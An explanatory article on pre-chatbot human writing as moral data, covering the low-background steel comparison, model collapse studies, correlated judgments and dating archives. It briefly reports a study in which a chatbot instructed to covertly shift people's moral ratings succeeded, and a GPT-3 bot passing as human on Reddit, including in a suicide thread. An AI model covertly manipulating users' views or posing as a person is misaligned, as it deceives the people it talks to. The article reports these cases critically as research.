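# Human writing from before chatbots as a limited source of moral data free of AI influence

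## Moral text, AI influence and the comparison with low-background steel

Human writing from before chatbots is text that people wrote before language models, the programs behind chatbots, came into general use. Most writers on the subject date the change to November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This older writing is of interest partly as moral data, meaning text in which people judge, advise, argue or tell stories about what is right, wrong, fair or decent. Anyone who wants to teach a model how people reason about such matters, or to compare its answers with theirs, has some reason to prefer text that no model helped to write. The stock of text reliably dated before the end of 2022 is large but no longer growing. People often compare it to low-background steel, which mills made before the first nuclear explosions and which instrument makers later salvaged because it was free of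 fallout. The comparison is useful up to a point, but it is misleading on some of the matters that are most important for moral text.

### How moral text gets into a model

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. During training, software compares those probabilities with the token the writer used, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token, so a confident wrong guess receives a large penalty.

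Over an enormous body of text, this procedure pushes the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the text. Suppose the words "You owe your brother an" are followed in the training data by "apology" nine times in ten and by "explanation" once. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A model can pick up moral attitudes this way that nobody set out to teach it, which is why guides to the field such as *Language Models* (2023) link a model's predictions to its training data.

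Much of that data comes from the open web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has copied hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008. According to the Mozilla Foundation, it supplied the vast majority of the data for the original model behind ChatGPT. Moral data is scattered through such a collection, mostly unlabeled. An advice column pairs somebody's dilemma with a verdict and the reasons for it. In a forum dispute, dozens of strangers judge the same quarrel and disagree. Sermons apply an old text to the congregation's present troubles. Court records preserve what people said in their own defense and what the judge decided. Op-eds and works of philosophy argue about policies and principles.

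Human judgment enters again after this first stage. Developers ask people to compare or correct the model's answers, then train the model further on their preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues describe it in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* as a "layer of manners" on top of what the model has already learned. Paid workers do most of the rating, though companies with many users also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from them.

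### How model output returns as training text

Since ChatGPT's release, people have used it to write emails, blog posts and poems, and have put much of the result online. Developers have kept scraping the web for new training text, so some of what they collect is the output of earlier models, as Communications of the ACM's *The Collapse of GPT* explains. A chatbot's moral advice could enter the training data this way. A man might ask a chatbot whether he should lend money to his sister again, like the answer, and post it under his own name in reply to a stranger with a similar problem. If a crawler copies the page, the next model could train on the reply as another example of what people think about lending to relatives.

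AI influence can also enter at the rating stage. Matt Rickard, a software engineer who wrote an early essay on the problem, pointed out that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, were already using language models to do their work. A developer who pays for human judgments may therefore receive judgments made by a model.

Burden and colleagues compare training models on the output of earlier models to photocopying a photocopy. Their main worry is model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy as this training is repeated. Collectors of moral data also have the simpler worry that text taken as a record of human opinion may partly reflect AI output, even if the next model works perfectly.

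The dividing line is November 2022, when public access to the technology increased the volume of automated text, rather than the date the technology was invented. Automated text existed earlier. In *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (2025), Rajiv Pant, a former technology chief at two American newspapers, recalls that the Associated Press described its automated reports on company earnings in 2015. He calls an article's date "useful context, not an authorship certificate," since a piece from 2021 may involve automation and one from 2025 may involve none.

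Many people call the presence of AI-written text in a collection "contamination." Among AI developers, as Burden and colleagues note, the word usually means that test questions have leaked into the training data, so a model scores well because it has seen the answers. Either problem can occur without the other. A philosophy exam from 1995 contains no AI-written text, but it is spoiled as a test if it is in the training data. Old public archives are especially exposed to this problem because developers have had years to copy them. The term "AI influence" avoids the ambiguity. It covers any way a language model has shaped a text's words or ideas, including when a person takes the argument from a chatbot but writes every sentence alone.

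### What happened to steel

Mills turn pig iron into steel by blowing gas through the molten metal to remove impurities. Hackaday's *Low Background Steel* describes how the Bessemer process used ordinary air for this. By the middle of the twentieth century many mills were switching to pure oxygen, but that also came from the atmosphere, so contaminants in the air could still end up in the steel. The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, and the many tests that followed left traces of radioactive substances such as cobalt-60 in the air.

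The radioactive traces in newer steel made no difference to a bridge, but they mattered in a room built to measure very faint radiation, because the walls would add a signal of their own. Instrument makers therefore looked for steel from before 1945, and warships were a convenient source. The best-documented case is the battleship USS Indiana, which the US Navy launched in 1941 and sold for scrap in the early 1960s. A veterans' hospital near Chicago took 65 tons of its steel for a chamber that measured radioactivity in a patient's whole body. Moeller, in *The Battleship in Building One*, quotes the hospital's 1966 explanation that such steel "had not been subjected to man-made radioactive fallout."

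Another 210 tons of the hull became a shielded room in Utah. In 1988 the room moved to Richland, Washington, where staff used it to check nuclear workers for radioactive material in their bodies. Lynch (2007), in *A Historically Significant Shield for In Vivo Measurements*, reports that its walls are 30 centimeters thick and that, over an important range of energies, the background radiation inside is one-fiftieth of that outside. Most of that reduction comes from the thickness of the walls, but the age of the steel also matters because it keeps the shield from becoming a source of radiation itself.

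Some steel from the German fleet that Admiral Ludwig von Reuter sank at Scapa Flow, Scotland, in 1919 went into medical shielding. Connect Savannah calls the romantic legend about this steel exaggerated, because salvagers had raised most of the ships in the 1920s and 1930s and old American warships supplied plenty of metal.

The shortage eased after the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963 moved most testing underground. The last atmospheric test was in 1980. At its peak, testing added about 0.11 millisieverts a year to a natural background of 2.4, but by 2008 it added only 0.005. New steel is now clean enough for most sensitive instruments, and old steel is in demand only for the most exacting work. Even some of that work can use new steel. Pant cites a 2016 paper from PandaX-II, a dark matter experiment in China, whose builders used newly made low-background stainless steel for a pressure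 vessel.

### Who applied the comparison to text

On December 5, 2022, five days after ChatGPT appeared, the artist and programmer Kyle McDonald published a post that, as Pant notes, connected the steel in sensitive detectors with data from before 2022 for future AI. Rickard (2023) discussed the idea briefly and fairly even-handedly the following June in *The Low-Background Steel of AI*. He expected text "unmodified by AI" to become increasingly hard to find, but allowed that this might do no harm. Spelling and grammar checkers had been altering human prose for years without obviously holding models back, and purely human collections such as the forum Reddit are full of mistakes and bias that a developer might be glad to leave out. In moral data, however, bias is not always an error to remove, because it is sometimes the opinion that a collector set out to record.

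In March 2023, John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, registered the domain lowbackgroundsteel.ai and began listing sources of data from before the AI boom. One entry is the Arctic Code Vault, a snapshot of the software on the code-sharing site GitHub on February 2, 2020. Such an entry is useful because its contents were fixed on a known day, although the vault contains programs rather than moral argument. Graham-Cumming told The Register (2025) that he liked the idea of "a repository of known human-created stuff."

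Graham-Cumming had modest aims for the site, which he described in a June 2025 blog post, "Low-background Steel: content without AI contamination." In a discussion of the post that frontpage reproduces, one reader admired the comparison but claimed to be less "allergic" to AI content than some people. Graham-Cumming replied that he wasn't allergic to it either and wanted to "keep track of stuff that we know humans made." He also raised the open question "Does this matter?" with The Register.

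His doubt came from POPFile, an email-sorting program he wrote in the early 2000s. He found that it worked well when it retrained on decisions it had made with fairly high confidence, and that it even adapted to spammers' new tricks this way. But POPFile is weaker evidence than it looks, because it generated only the labels, for emails that came from outside. When a model trains on machine-written advice, the text itself is machine-generated.

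What happened to wordfreq illustrates the problem. Robyn Speer built the database to record how often people use particular words in more than 40 languages. According to *wordfreq*, the project's documentation, it drew on eight kinds of text, including Wikipedia, film subtitles, news, books, Twitter and Reddit. For each word, it discarded the highest and lowest frequencies and averaged the rest. Discarding the extremes works well against one odd source but gives much less protection when the same distortion enters several sources at once, which chatbots had made likely.

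In 2024 Speer announced that the wordfreq data, a snapshot of language through about 2021, would no longer be updated. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, she wrote that she doubted anyone had "reliable information" about how people have used language since 2021. Her example was "delve," which ChatGPT used so heavily that, by one analysis she cites, the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold, or one point on wordfreq's logarithmic scale. The web had always contained spam, but Speer said the older kind "was manageable," as quoted by Slashdot.

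AI text was only one of Speer's reasons. X, formerly Twitter, had closed its raw data feed, and Reddit had stopped providing public archives and begun selling them at a price she thought only OpenAI would pay. She also no longer wanted to do work that might benefit generative AI. An archivist who kept out all AI influence would still face restricted access to data and the concern that the work might benefit generative AI.

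Maurice Chiodo, a researcher at the University of Cambridge and one of Burden's co-authors, said in remarks that Futurism's *Sloppy Seconds* reproduces that a person who collects data from before 2022 can be "fairly confident" of minimal contamination, if any. He then said more bluntly that everything before that date is "safe, fine, clean" and everything after it is "dirty." His first statement is more accurate, because a model is much less likely to have shaped text from before 2022, but some later text is wholly human.

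### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A buyer of steel or text can rely on the material's age instead of examining it, because the source of contamination did not yet exist or was still rare when the material was made. Both materials can still become contaminated later. Welding rods that contain thorium can make pre-war steel radioactive, and a person can revise an old web page with a chatbot while leaving the original date at the top. Burden and colleagues warn that date stamps are easy to change.

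The comparison is weaker on supply. A plate from the Indiana can shield only one room at a time, whereas many laboratories can use the same advice column at once. Text is scarce because of who owns it. Burden and colleagues observe that email, messaging and storage companies hold huge private collections from before 2022 that newcomers cannot get, and propose legal duties to share them. Unlike steel, an archive also becomes less useful for testing how a model handles unfamiliar cases as it circulates more widely as training data.

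One commenter on Graham-Cumming's post called pre-AI writing the "one thing we can never make more of." That is true of its date, but most people care about human authorship, and Pant points out that people still produce original work without AI, just as manufacturers can produce new low-background steel. (He has an interest here, having advised a company that brings publishers and AI developers together.) But AI can influence new human writing indirectly, in a way that has no good parallel in steelmaking. A steel manufacturer can choose clean ingredients and test the result, while a columnist who never opens a chatbot still reads articles, emails and comments that other people wrote with one, and may pick up a phrase or a way of framing a dispute without knowing where it came from.

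Low-background steel and pre-chatbot text differ most in measurement. Radiation is a physical quantity, and health physicists can work out in advance the smallest amount their instruments will detect. At Richland, Lynch and his colleagues set the threshold so that a person with no contamination would set off a false alarm 5 percent of the time. They calculated the smallest detectable amount from that threshold, the detector's calibration and the length of the scan. For cobalt-60, it was about 50 becquerels, or 50 atomic decays a second, in a ten-minute scan. The Chicago chamber was so sensitive that it once detected the radium paint on a veteran's old watch.

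A detector can measure radioactive contamination in steel, but no comparable test can show whether a model wrote a paragraph. A person and a model can write a sincere apology in the same words, so a reader must infer authorship from style, circumstances or records of how the text was produced. Burden and colleagues describe the available methods of detecting and removing AI text as not very effective. Knowing that a model was involved also doesn't settle whether anything is wrong with the text. Pant argues that calling writing contaminated is a judgment, and that whoever makes it should name the defect, such as factual error or loss of variety. A model's translation, checked by a bilingual editor, may faithfully convey a grandmother's moral views, while a reply that a model wrote for someone with no view of the matter doesn't convey any person's moral views.

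Buyers of steel could solve much of their problem by waiting, because fallout declined after a few governments stopped producing it and the radioactive atoms already in the air settled or decayed. AI writing, by contrast, has millions of sources, and no treaty restrains it. Text on the web does not decay as fallout does, and people copy, quote and summarize it. Burden and colleagues expect that the later a developer collects web data, the more AI text the data will contain.

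The last difference is that old text goes out of date, unlike old steel. Iron from 1940 stops gamma rays as well as iron from this year, but language changes, and so do the situations that people need to judge. Pant notes that writers raised this objection within months of the first comparisons. A guest essay in The Luddite in May 2023 observed that changing language gives models a continuing need for new data, and Scientific American added that July that old data alone would not be enough because the world changes. Wordfreq will never include a word coined in 2025. An archive of advice columns that ends in 2021 can contain a lot about honesty, grief and good manners, but no letter from someone who has just learned that a chatbot wrote a friend's condolence note.

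## Deciding what the text is for and whether AI influence spoils it

People collect moral data for at least three purposes. A developer may want to train a model on the full range of human moral views, including rare ones. A researcher may want evidence of what people conclude when they judge a question independently. Anyone who studies the effects of chatbots needs a baseline record of how people judged and wrote before chatbots. AI influence harms each use differently, so a text that is useless as a baseline may still be good for training.

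### Training material and the loss of rare views

The main worry about training is model collapse, which Burden and colleagues illustrate with hats. Suppose 1 percent of people wear red hats, everyone else wears blue, and a model learns from a random sample of 20 people. The chance that all 20 wear blue is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, and a model trained on such a sample would write only about blue hats. If its output then lowers red hats to 0.5 percent of the hats mentioned online, the chance that the next sample of 20 contains no red hats rises to about 90 percent.

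On average, the sampling represents red hats accurately, because they are overrepresented in the other 18 percent of samples, where at least one person in 20 wears red. But a model that learns from a sample with no red hats has no way to restore them, and if later models learn only from earlier ones, the loss is permanent. The equivalent in moral data might be a handful of Jain arguments against eating root vegetables, in a collection where nearly all the writing on food ethics is about meat.

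The best-known experiment is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Over the generations, the output concentrated on text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but it also included more and more errors that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. But when the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

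Most early experiments on model collapse threw away the old data after each round, which nobody does with the web. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this practice with adding each model's output to all the earlier data. Their language models got worse when new data replaced the old, but not when the data accumulated. They also analyzed a simplified case, a chain of linear regressions, and proved that with replacement the squared error after *n* rounds is *n* times the error after the first. When data accumulates, the multiplier is instead 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The error stays bounded because the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/*i*² of the first round's error.

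A limit on average error doesn't guarantee that rare things survive. In the same team's experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data preserved large differences such as gender, but the later models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. Unusual moral views could be lost in the same way, because they are also rare. The language experiment is also weak evidence about human writing, because its "real" data consisted of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written.

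Some of the disagreement over model collapse is about what the term means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions, which they sorted into three families: rising error on real data, distortion of the range of outputs, and falling returns from additional data. One image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said it was not collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues think catastrophic failure is unlikely, since developers keep old data and filter new data. But they expect some rare content to be lost, and they don't know how much or how fast.

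Work from 2026 has not settled how much human text is needed to prevent model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), prevention takes more human data than earlier work implied, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. In *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) accept much of what Schaeffer and colleagues say but object that the reassuring parts assume plentiful data. Small languages and minority communities lack this, so generated text can overwhelm their data sooner. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues worry more about models becoming narrow than about models producing gibberish.

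*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) is the most useful recent study for a collector. It separates two losses that are easy to confuse. One is the loss of rare content through copying in a fixed world. Le trained simple word-counting models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* for twelve generations and tracked the words outside the thousand most common. With no fresh human text, the training data kept 20 percent of these rare words. It kept 49 percent with 10 percent fresh text and 86 percent with half fresh text. When Le kept all the past data, no rare words were lost.

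Even a perfect copy goes out of date when the world changes. Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each of them to a city, and moved some of them between generations of models. When 40 percent moved each time and 30 percent of the training text was fresh, models that built on their predecessors' internal numbers gave a person's former city 21 percent of the time. Models that received only fresh text did so at most 3 percent of the time. Keeping old human writing therefore protects well against copying errors but does not keep the information current. Moral opinions can go out of date in the same way. An archive from 1990 contains many opinions about same-sex marriage that their writers no longer hold.

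So a training collection can contain AI text, as long as it keeps a substantial body of human writing and its makers filter it with care. Le found that after ten generations, keeping the half of the generated text that a model rated most probable preserved only 5 percent of the rare words, while keeping a random half preserved 57 percent. Crude rules can do similar harm to human text. Jarvis and colleagues describe a widely used web collection whose makers dropped every page containing any of about 400 offensive words, which also removed the writing of people who were trying to reclaim those words.

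### Evidence of independent judgment

Suppose 1,000 people on a forum consider whether a nurse should report a friend who stole painkillers from the ward, and 60 percent say she should. If they judged independently, the usual margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If many of them had first asked the same chatbot, their answers would share any bias it introduced, and averaging would not remove that bias.

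Statisticians have a standard formula for this. Let *v* be the variance of one judgment and *r* the average correlation between any two. The sum of *n* judgments has variance *nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*, so their average has variance *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. Independent judgments would give *v*/*n*. The number of independent judgments that would be equally precise is therefore

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

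With *r* at 0.05, the 1,000 judgments count as only 1,000/50.95, or about 20 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to about 22. With *r* at 0.01, they count as about 91, and the margin is 10 points. Collecting more judgments hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. With *r* at 0.05, the first hundred judgments count as 17, and a million count as 20. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this kind for decision makers who consult several sources.

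A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice. If the judgments are ratings and the correlation comes entirely from a common push, *r* is the share of the total variance that the push contributes. At 5 percent, the push is less than a quarter as large as the ordinary differences between people. These values are illustrations, not measurements of chatbots' effect on moral opinion.

The formula matters only if the researcher wants to know what people would conclude without the common influence, or treats their agreement as evidence that the conclusion is right. A pollster who wants to know what the public thinks today can count AI-influenced opinions like any others. The formula also describes the precision of an average rather than the reliability of a majority vote, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out. The reliability of a vote depends on the source of the correlation as well as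 its size. Suppose that on 5 percent of questions everyone in a crowd of 1,000 copies one person, and on the rest they each judge alone, so the correlation is 0.05. If each member is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. The formula treats this crowd as equivalent to about 20 independent people, whose majority would be right only about 81 percent of the time.

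People's views were not independent of one another before chatbots either. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) notes that people watch the same news, browse the same websites and have the same cognitive biases as those around them. A thousand letters to a newspaper in 1985 may draw heavily on one syndicated columnist or one Sunday's sermons. Older text is better in this respect only if chatbots make people's views more correlated than they already were.

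Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that reliance on the same few models makes people's language and reasoning more alike. One model can advise people in places that had little contact before, whereas a columnist's readers mostly shared a country and a language. Using models from different companies may not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than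 one. These were language problems, and the models might agree more or less on moral ones.

Overlap among models affects human testimony only if people take their advice. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. Their ratings moved in the intended direction, whether toward strictness or leniency, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Conversations with a control chatbot did not change their ratings. The participants found the two chatbots equally likable and did not realize that the first was trying to persuade them, so asking writers whether a chatbot swayed them may not reveal much. The sample is small and ordinary chatbots don't have such instructions, so the study shows only that such influence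 is possible.

### A baseline for measuring change

Text used as a baseline has to meet the strictest requirements. Shumailov and colleagues could measure how their later models drifted because they could score those models' output with the first model, which was trained on real text. Someone who wants to know whether forum advice has become more forgiving since 2022 needs a similar baseline.

AI text in the baseline makes the change look smaller than it is. Suppose AI-influenced replies recommend forgiveness more often than human ones by some constant amount, and 40 percent of today's replies are AI-influenced. A researcher who compares today's replies with a clean baseline will measure 40 percent of that difference. If 10 percent of the baseline is also AI-influenced, the researcher will measure only 30 percent, underestimating the effect by a quarter. The same 10 percent might do no noticeable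 harm in a collection used for training.

A frozen archive is useful as a baseline because it never changes. But the later text has to come from similar people writing in similar places about similar troubles, or the comparison will pick up those differences too. Even a perfect match shows only that judgments changed, not why. Le could attribute outdated answers to copying because he ran other models through the same changing world using only fresh text. Society has no such control group, and the same years also brought the aftermath of a pandemic, new laws and much political argument, any of which may have changed how readily people forgive each other.

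### Does the origin of a moral view matter?

All of this assumes that AI influence on moral views is a problem, and there is a good case that it isn't. A moral claim should be judged by the reasons for it. If a chatbot points out that a landlord should return a deposit because the tenant left the flat as she found it, the argument is as good as it would be from a judge. Rejecting it because it came from a chatbot would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin. People also get their moral views from parents, teachers, scripture, novels and friends, and we don't usually say that a woman's belief in honesty isn't hers because she learned it from her mother. If she talks a problem through with a chatbot, changes her mind and acts on her new view at some personal sacrifice, it's hard to see what more she would have to do to be sincere.

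People may even think more freely when advised by an AI than when influenced by other people. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports interviews with people who had made moral decisions after learning what other people, or an AI, had decided. Some who faced other people described anxiety and a fear of judgment. Those who faced an AI tended to give it little authority, and one asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" When the AI gave reasons, participants shifted from emotional reactions toward more analytic reflection.

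That finding bears on what the philosopher John Rawls required of moral judgments before they could count as evidence. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described a method called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments against each other until they fit. Rawls allowed only considered judgments into this process. He excluded judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer, because people often go wrong in these conditions. He did not require people to reach their judgments without help, and he wanted them to weigh the relevant philosophical arguments, whoever had made them. By this standard, a calm opinion that somebody formed with a chatbot can qualify. A judgment written before 2022 doesn't qualify just because of its date, and one made in a furious forum reply from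 2014 would be excluded.

An earlier paper by Rawls, "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), adds a condition that raises a more serious problem for AI-assisted judgments. A considered judgment must not come from consciously applying a moral principle. Rawls wanted to test principles by whether they fit people's judgments, and the test would be circular if people had used those principles to make the judgments. An AI developer's test could be circular in the same way even if nobody consciously applied a principle. Suppose the developer trains a chatbot to put personal autonomy first, millions of people consult the chatbot about their families, and the developer then finds that the public's judgments support putting autonomy first. Those people may all be sincere and have good reasons, but their agreement would still be poor evidence for the principle because the principle helped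 to produce it.

The objection therefore applies to assessing arguments but not to counting opinions. A reader can assess an argument without knowing who wrote it, because its force doesn't depend on how many people make it. The weight of a count depends on how many people reached the view independently, so copies add nothing. If 500 replies tell the landlord to return the deposit for the reason that a chatbot supplied, a collector has one argument to examine and an unknown number of independent judgments, possibly close to one.

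How people use the advice also matters. In Le's mathematical model of people who consult an AI, those who repeat its answers pass its errors on to the next AI, while those who check and correct the answers supply it with new information. Moral advice is harder to check than an address, but people can test it against cases they know well. A reply from someone who did that is better evidence than a pasted answer, though the two may read alike. Where a text came from can also matter to its argument, when one of the premises is the writer's own experience. "I nursed my father for six years, and I would not ask it of my children" supports an argument only if the writer really did nurse their father.

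For each purpose, then, a collector needs a different kind of purity:

| Use | What AI influence can damage | Purity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | The range of views, starting with the rarest | Moderate. Some AI text is tolerable if the collector keeps a large body of human writing and doesn't filter out unusual views. The safe proportion is unsettled. |
| Evidence of independent judgment | The number of separate judgments behind an apparent consensus | High for ideas, lower for wording. A model may correct the grammar, but the writer must have reached the verdict without a push that many others shared. |
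| Baseline for later change | The size of the measured change | Very high for both ideas and wording, with reliable dates, no later additions, and comparable writers and topics on both sides of the date. |

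## Setting a cutoff date and keeping later text out

Collectors who want text with little AI influence usually select it by when it was written, because dates are easier to check than authorship. In this process, called vintage filtering, they choose a cutoff date, look for copies made before it, strip out anything editors or websites have added since, test the rest for text from after the cutoff, and report any later material they find but cannot remove.

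The best evidence on how well a cutoff date keeps out later text comes from vintage language models, which researchers train only on text from before a chosen date. Such a model should contain no information about later events. If a model with a 1930 cutoff can describe the United Nations, some later text must have got into its training data.

### Choosing the date

| Cutoff | Machine text it still lets in | What the collector gives up |
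|---|---|---|
| November 2022, before ChatGPT | Output of GPT-2 and GPT-3, machine translation, spam | Everything since chatbots came into general use |
| May 2020, before GPT-3 | Output of GPT-2, machine translation, spam | Most of the pandemic as well |
| February 2019, before GPT-2 | Machine translation, spam, phrases suggested by email programs | All of the pandemic as well |
| End of 1930 | None, except through misdated or altered copies | Nearly a century of moral life, and all writing that began online |

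Text from before ChatGPT contains less AI writing than later text, but it does contain some. OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, could already write fluent paragraphs, and people posted some of them online. In October 2020, a bot built on GPT-3 answered questions on AskReddit, one of Reddit's largest forums, for about a week before a reader exposed it. It even replied in a thread about suicidal thoughts, where someone collecting moral data might look for heartfelt advice.

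OpenAI's models produced much less text in 2021 than in 2024. OpenAI reported in March 2021 that GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day for its customers. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) puts the company's output by 2024 at a reported 100 billion words a day. Nobody knows how much of this text reached public web pages.

Other machine text is older than GPT-2. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026), a study of company blogs, cites research showing that much of the web's multilingual content is mass machine translation, often of poor pages meant to attract search traffic. An advice page in eight languages may contain one person's opinion, which a careless collector would count as eight judgments from eight countries. Websites can also add machine text to old pages, such as an AI-written summary above a newspaper column from 2015.

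The November 2022 cutoff is usually good enough for training material. A baseline has to be purer, but an earlier cutoff can exclude much of the available text. In Madler's collection of 2,250 human blog posts, 75.5 percent of the copies date from 2020 to 2022, so a cutoff at the end of 2019 would have discarded about three quarters of them. The simplest solution is to collect text up to November 2022, store each text's date, and let users apply an earlier cutoff. If a finding holds for both the 2019 and the 2022 versions, early model output probably didn't produce it.

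Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, chose a 1930 cutoff for their vintage model because American copyright on works from 1930 had just expired. This cutoff excludes all computer-written text, but the remaining text has scanning errors and reflects moral views very different from today's.

### How much text a cutoff leaves

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public human text from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. At an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that comes to roughly 440 trillion tokens. After they allowed for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They estimated that Common Crawl contains 130 trillion tokens and that the whole web, including pages search engines can't reach,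 contains 3,100 trillion.

These figures are for 2024. The team assumed that the indexed web grows by between 0 and 10 percent a year, so the stock at the end of 2022 would have been between about 420 and 510 trillion tokens. Any difference from the 2024 figure is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

Much of this text is unsuitable for training. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. In *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised study, the research group Epoch AI estimates an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, counting only text of adequate quality and allowing for its repeated use in training. If the trends of 2024 continued, the largest training runs would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

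Old text also disappears. Villalobos and colleagues gathered estimates that between 2 and 16 percent of web pages are lost each year. At those rates, between 8 and 50 percent of the pages online when ChatGPT was released would be gone four years later, unless somebody had kept copies.

A developer who runs short of old text can train on it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much this helps. Their largest, with 8.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), read 44 billion tokens four times. Its error on new text was only 0.5 percent higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They summarized their results in a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

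*D′* = *U* + *U R*\*(1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*)).

Here *U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R*\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes over a collection are worth about 3.7 collections of fresh text, and sixteen passes are worth about 10.5. Repeated passes can never be worth more than 16 collections.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly and found it lower than earlier work had. A token in the second pass is worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after about four to ten passes, depending on how much text the model reads for each of its parameters. For a fixed collection, the best number of passes fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.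 Some models did worse after many passes than after one, which the 2023 formula does not allow. Chai and Xiong also found that repeating a few samples many times does more damage than spreading the same amount of repetition over many samples, which is a risk for anyone who hopes to give a small moral collection more weight by repeating it inside a large general one.

Repetition also helps only with training. Ten passes over one woman's letter about her mother's will are still one judgment.

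Nobody seems to have measured what share of old text is moral data. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a breakdown of the 54 billion tokens used to train its vintage model, TypewriterLM. Parliamentary debates make up 0.36 percent and London criminal trials 0.07 percent. Almost 98 percent is library books on subjects from philosophy to science, so some of it is moral argument, but the catalog doesn't separate it from the rest.

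Moral writing is also likely to be a small share of the web, because most pages sell, report, explain or list things without judging anybody's conduct. If one token in a thousand in Common Crawl belonged to a moral judgment, argument or piece of advice, that would be 130 billion tokens, of which between 13 and 52 billion might survive quality filtering. By the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, this would be enough for a model of at most 2.6 billion parameters. Much moral talk also takes place in private messages and on closed platforms. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that messaging apps and closed platforms each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but thought that training on them would gravely violate privacy.

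### Establishing when people wrote each text

For recent text, the best evidence of age is a copy that an independent archive made at the time. Madler took blog posts from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of dated copies of web pages, using only copies made before ChatGPT's release. He then checked the posts for mentions of things that did not yet exist on their claimed dates, and found such mentions in 0.08 percent of them. An archived copy proves only that the text existed by the day the copy was made. A cryptographic timestamp would be harder to forge, but few old pages have one.

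Dates assigned later are much less reliable, even in good libraries. Luo and colleagues filtered their largest source, scanned books from Harvard's library, by each item's main date. For an ordinary book that is the year of printing, but for a journal or series it can be the year of the first volume, so later volumes can pass the filter. Asked when Czechoslovakia was founded, TypewriterLM answered 1918, five years after its cutoff. They traced the answer to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An early version of the model could also describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

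A forum thread can have the same problem. Its date is usually that of the opening post, but people may keep replying for years. A 2021 thread about a wedding quarrel, if collected from the live site, may include verdicts that someone pasted from a chatbot in 2024. The collector should date every reply separately, and preferably take the whole thread from an archived copy.

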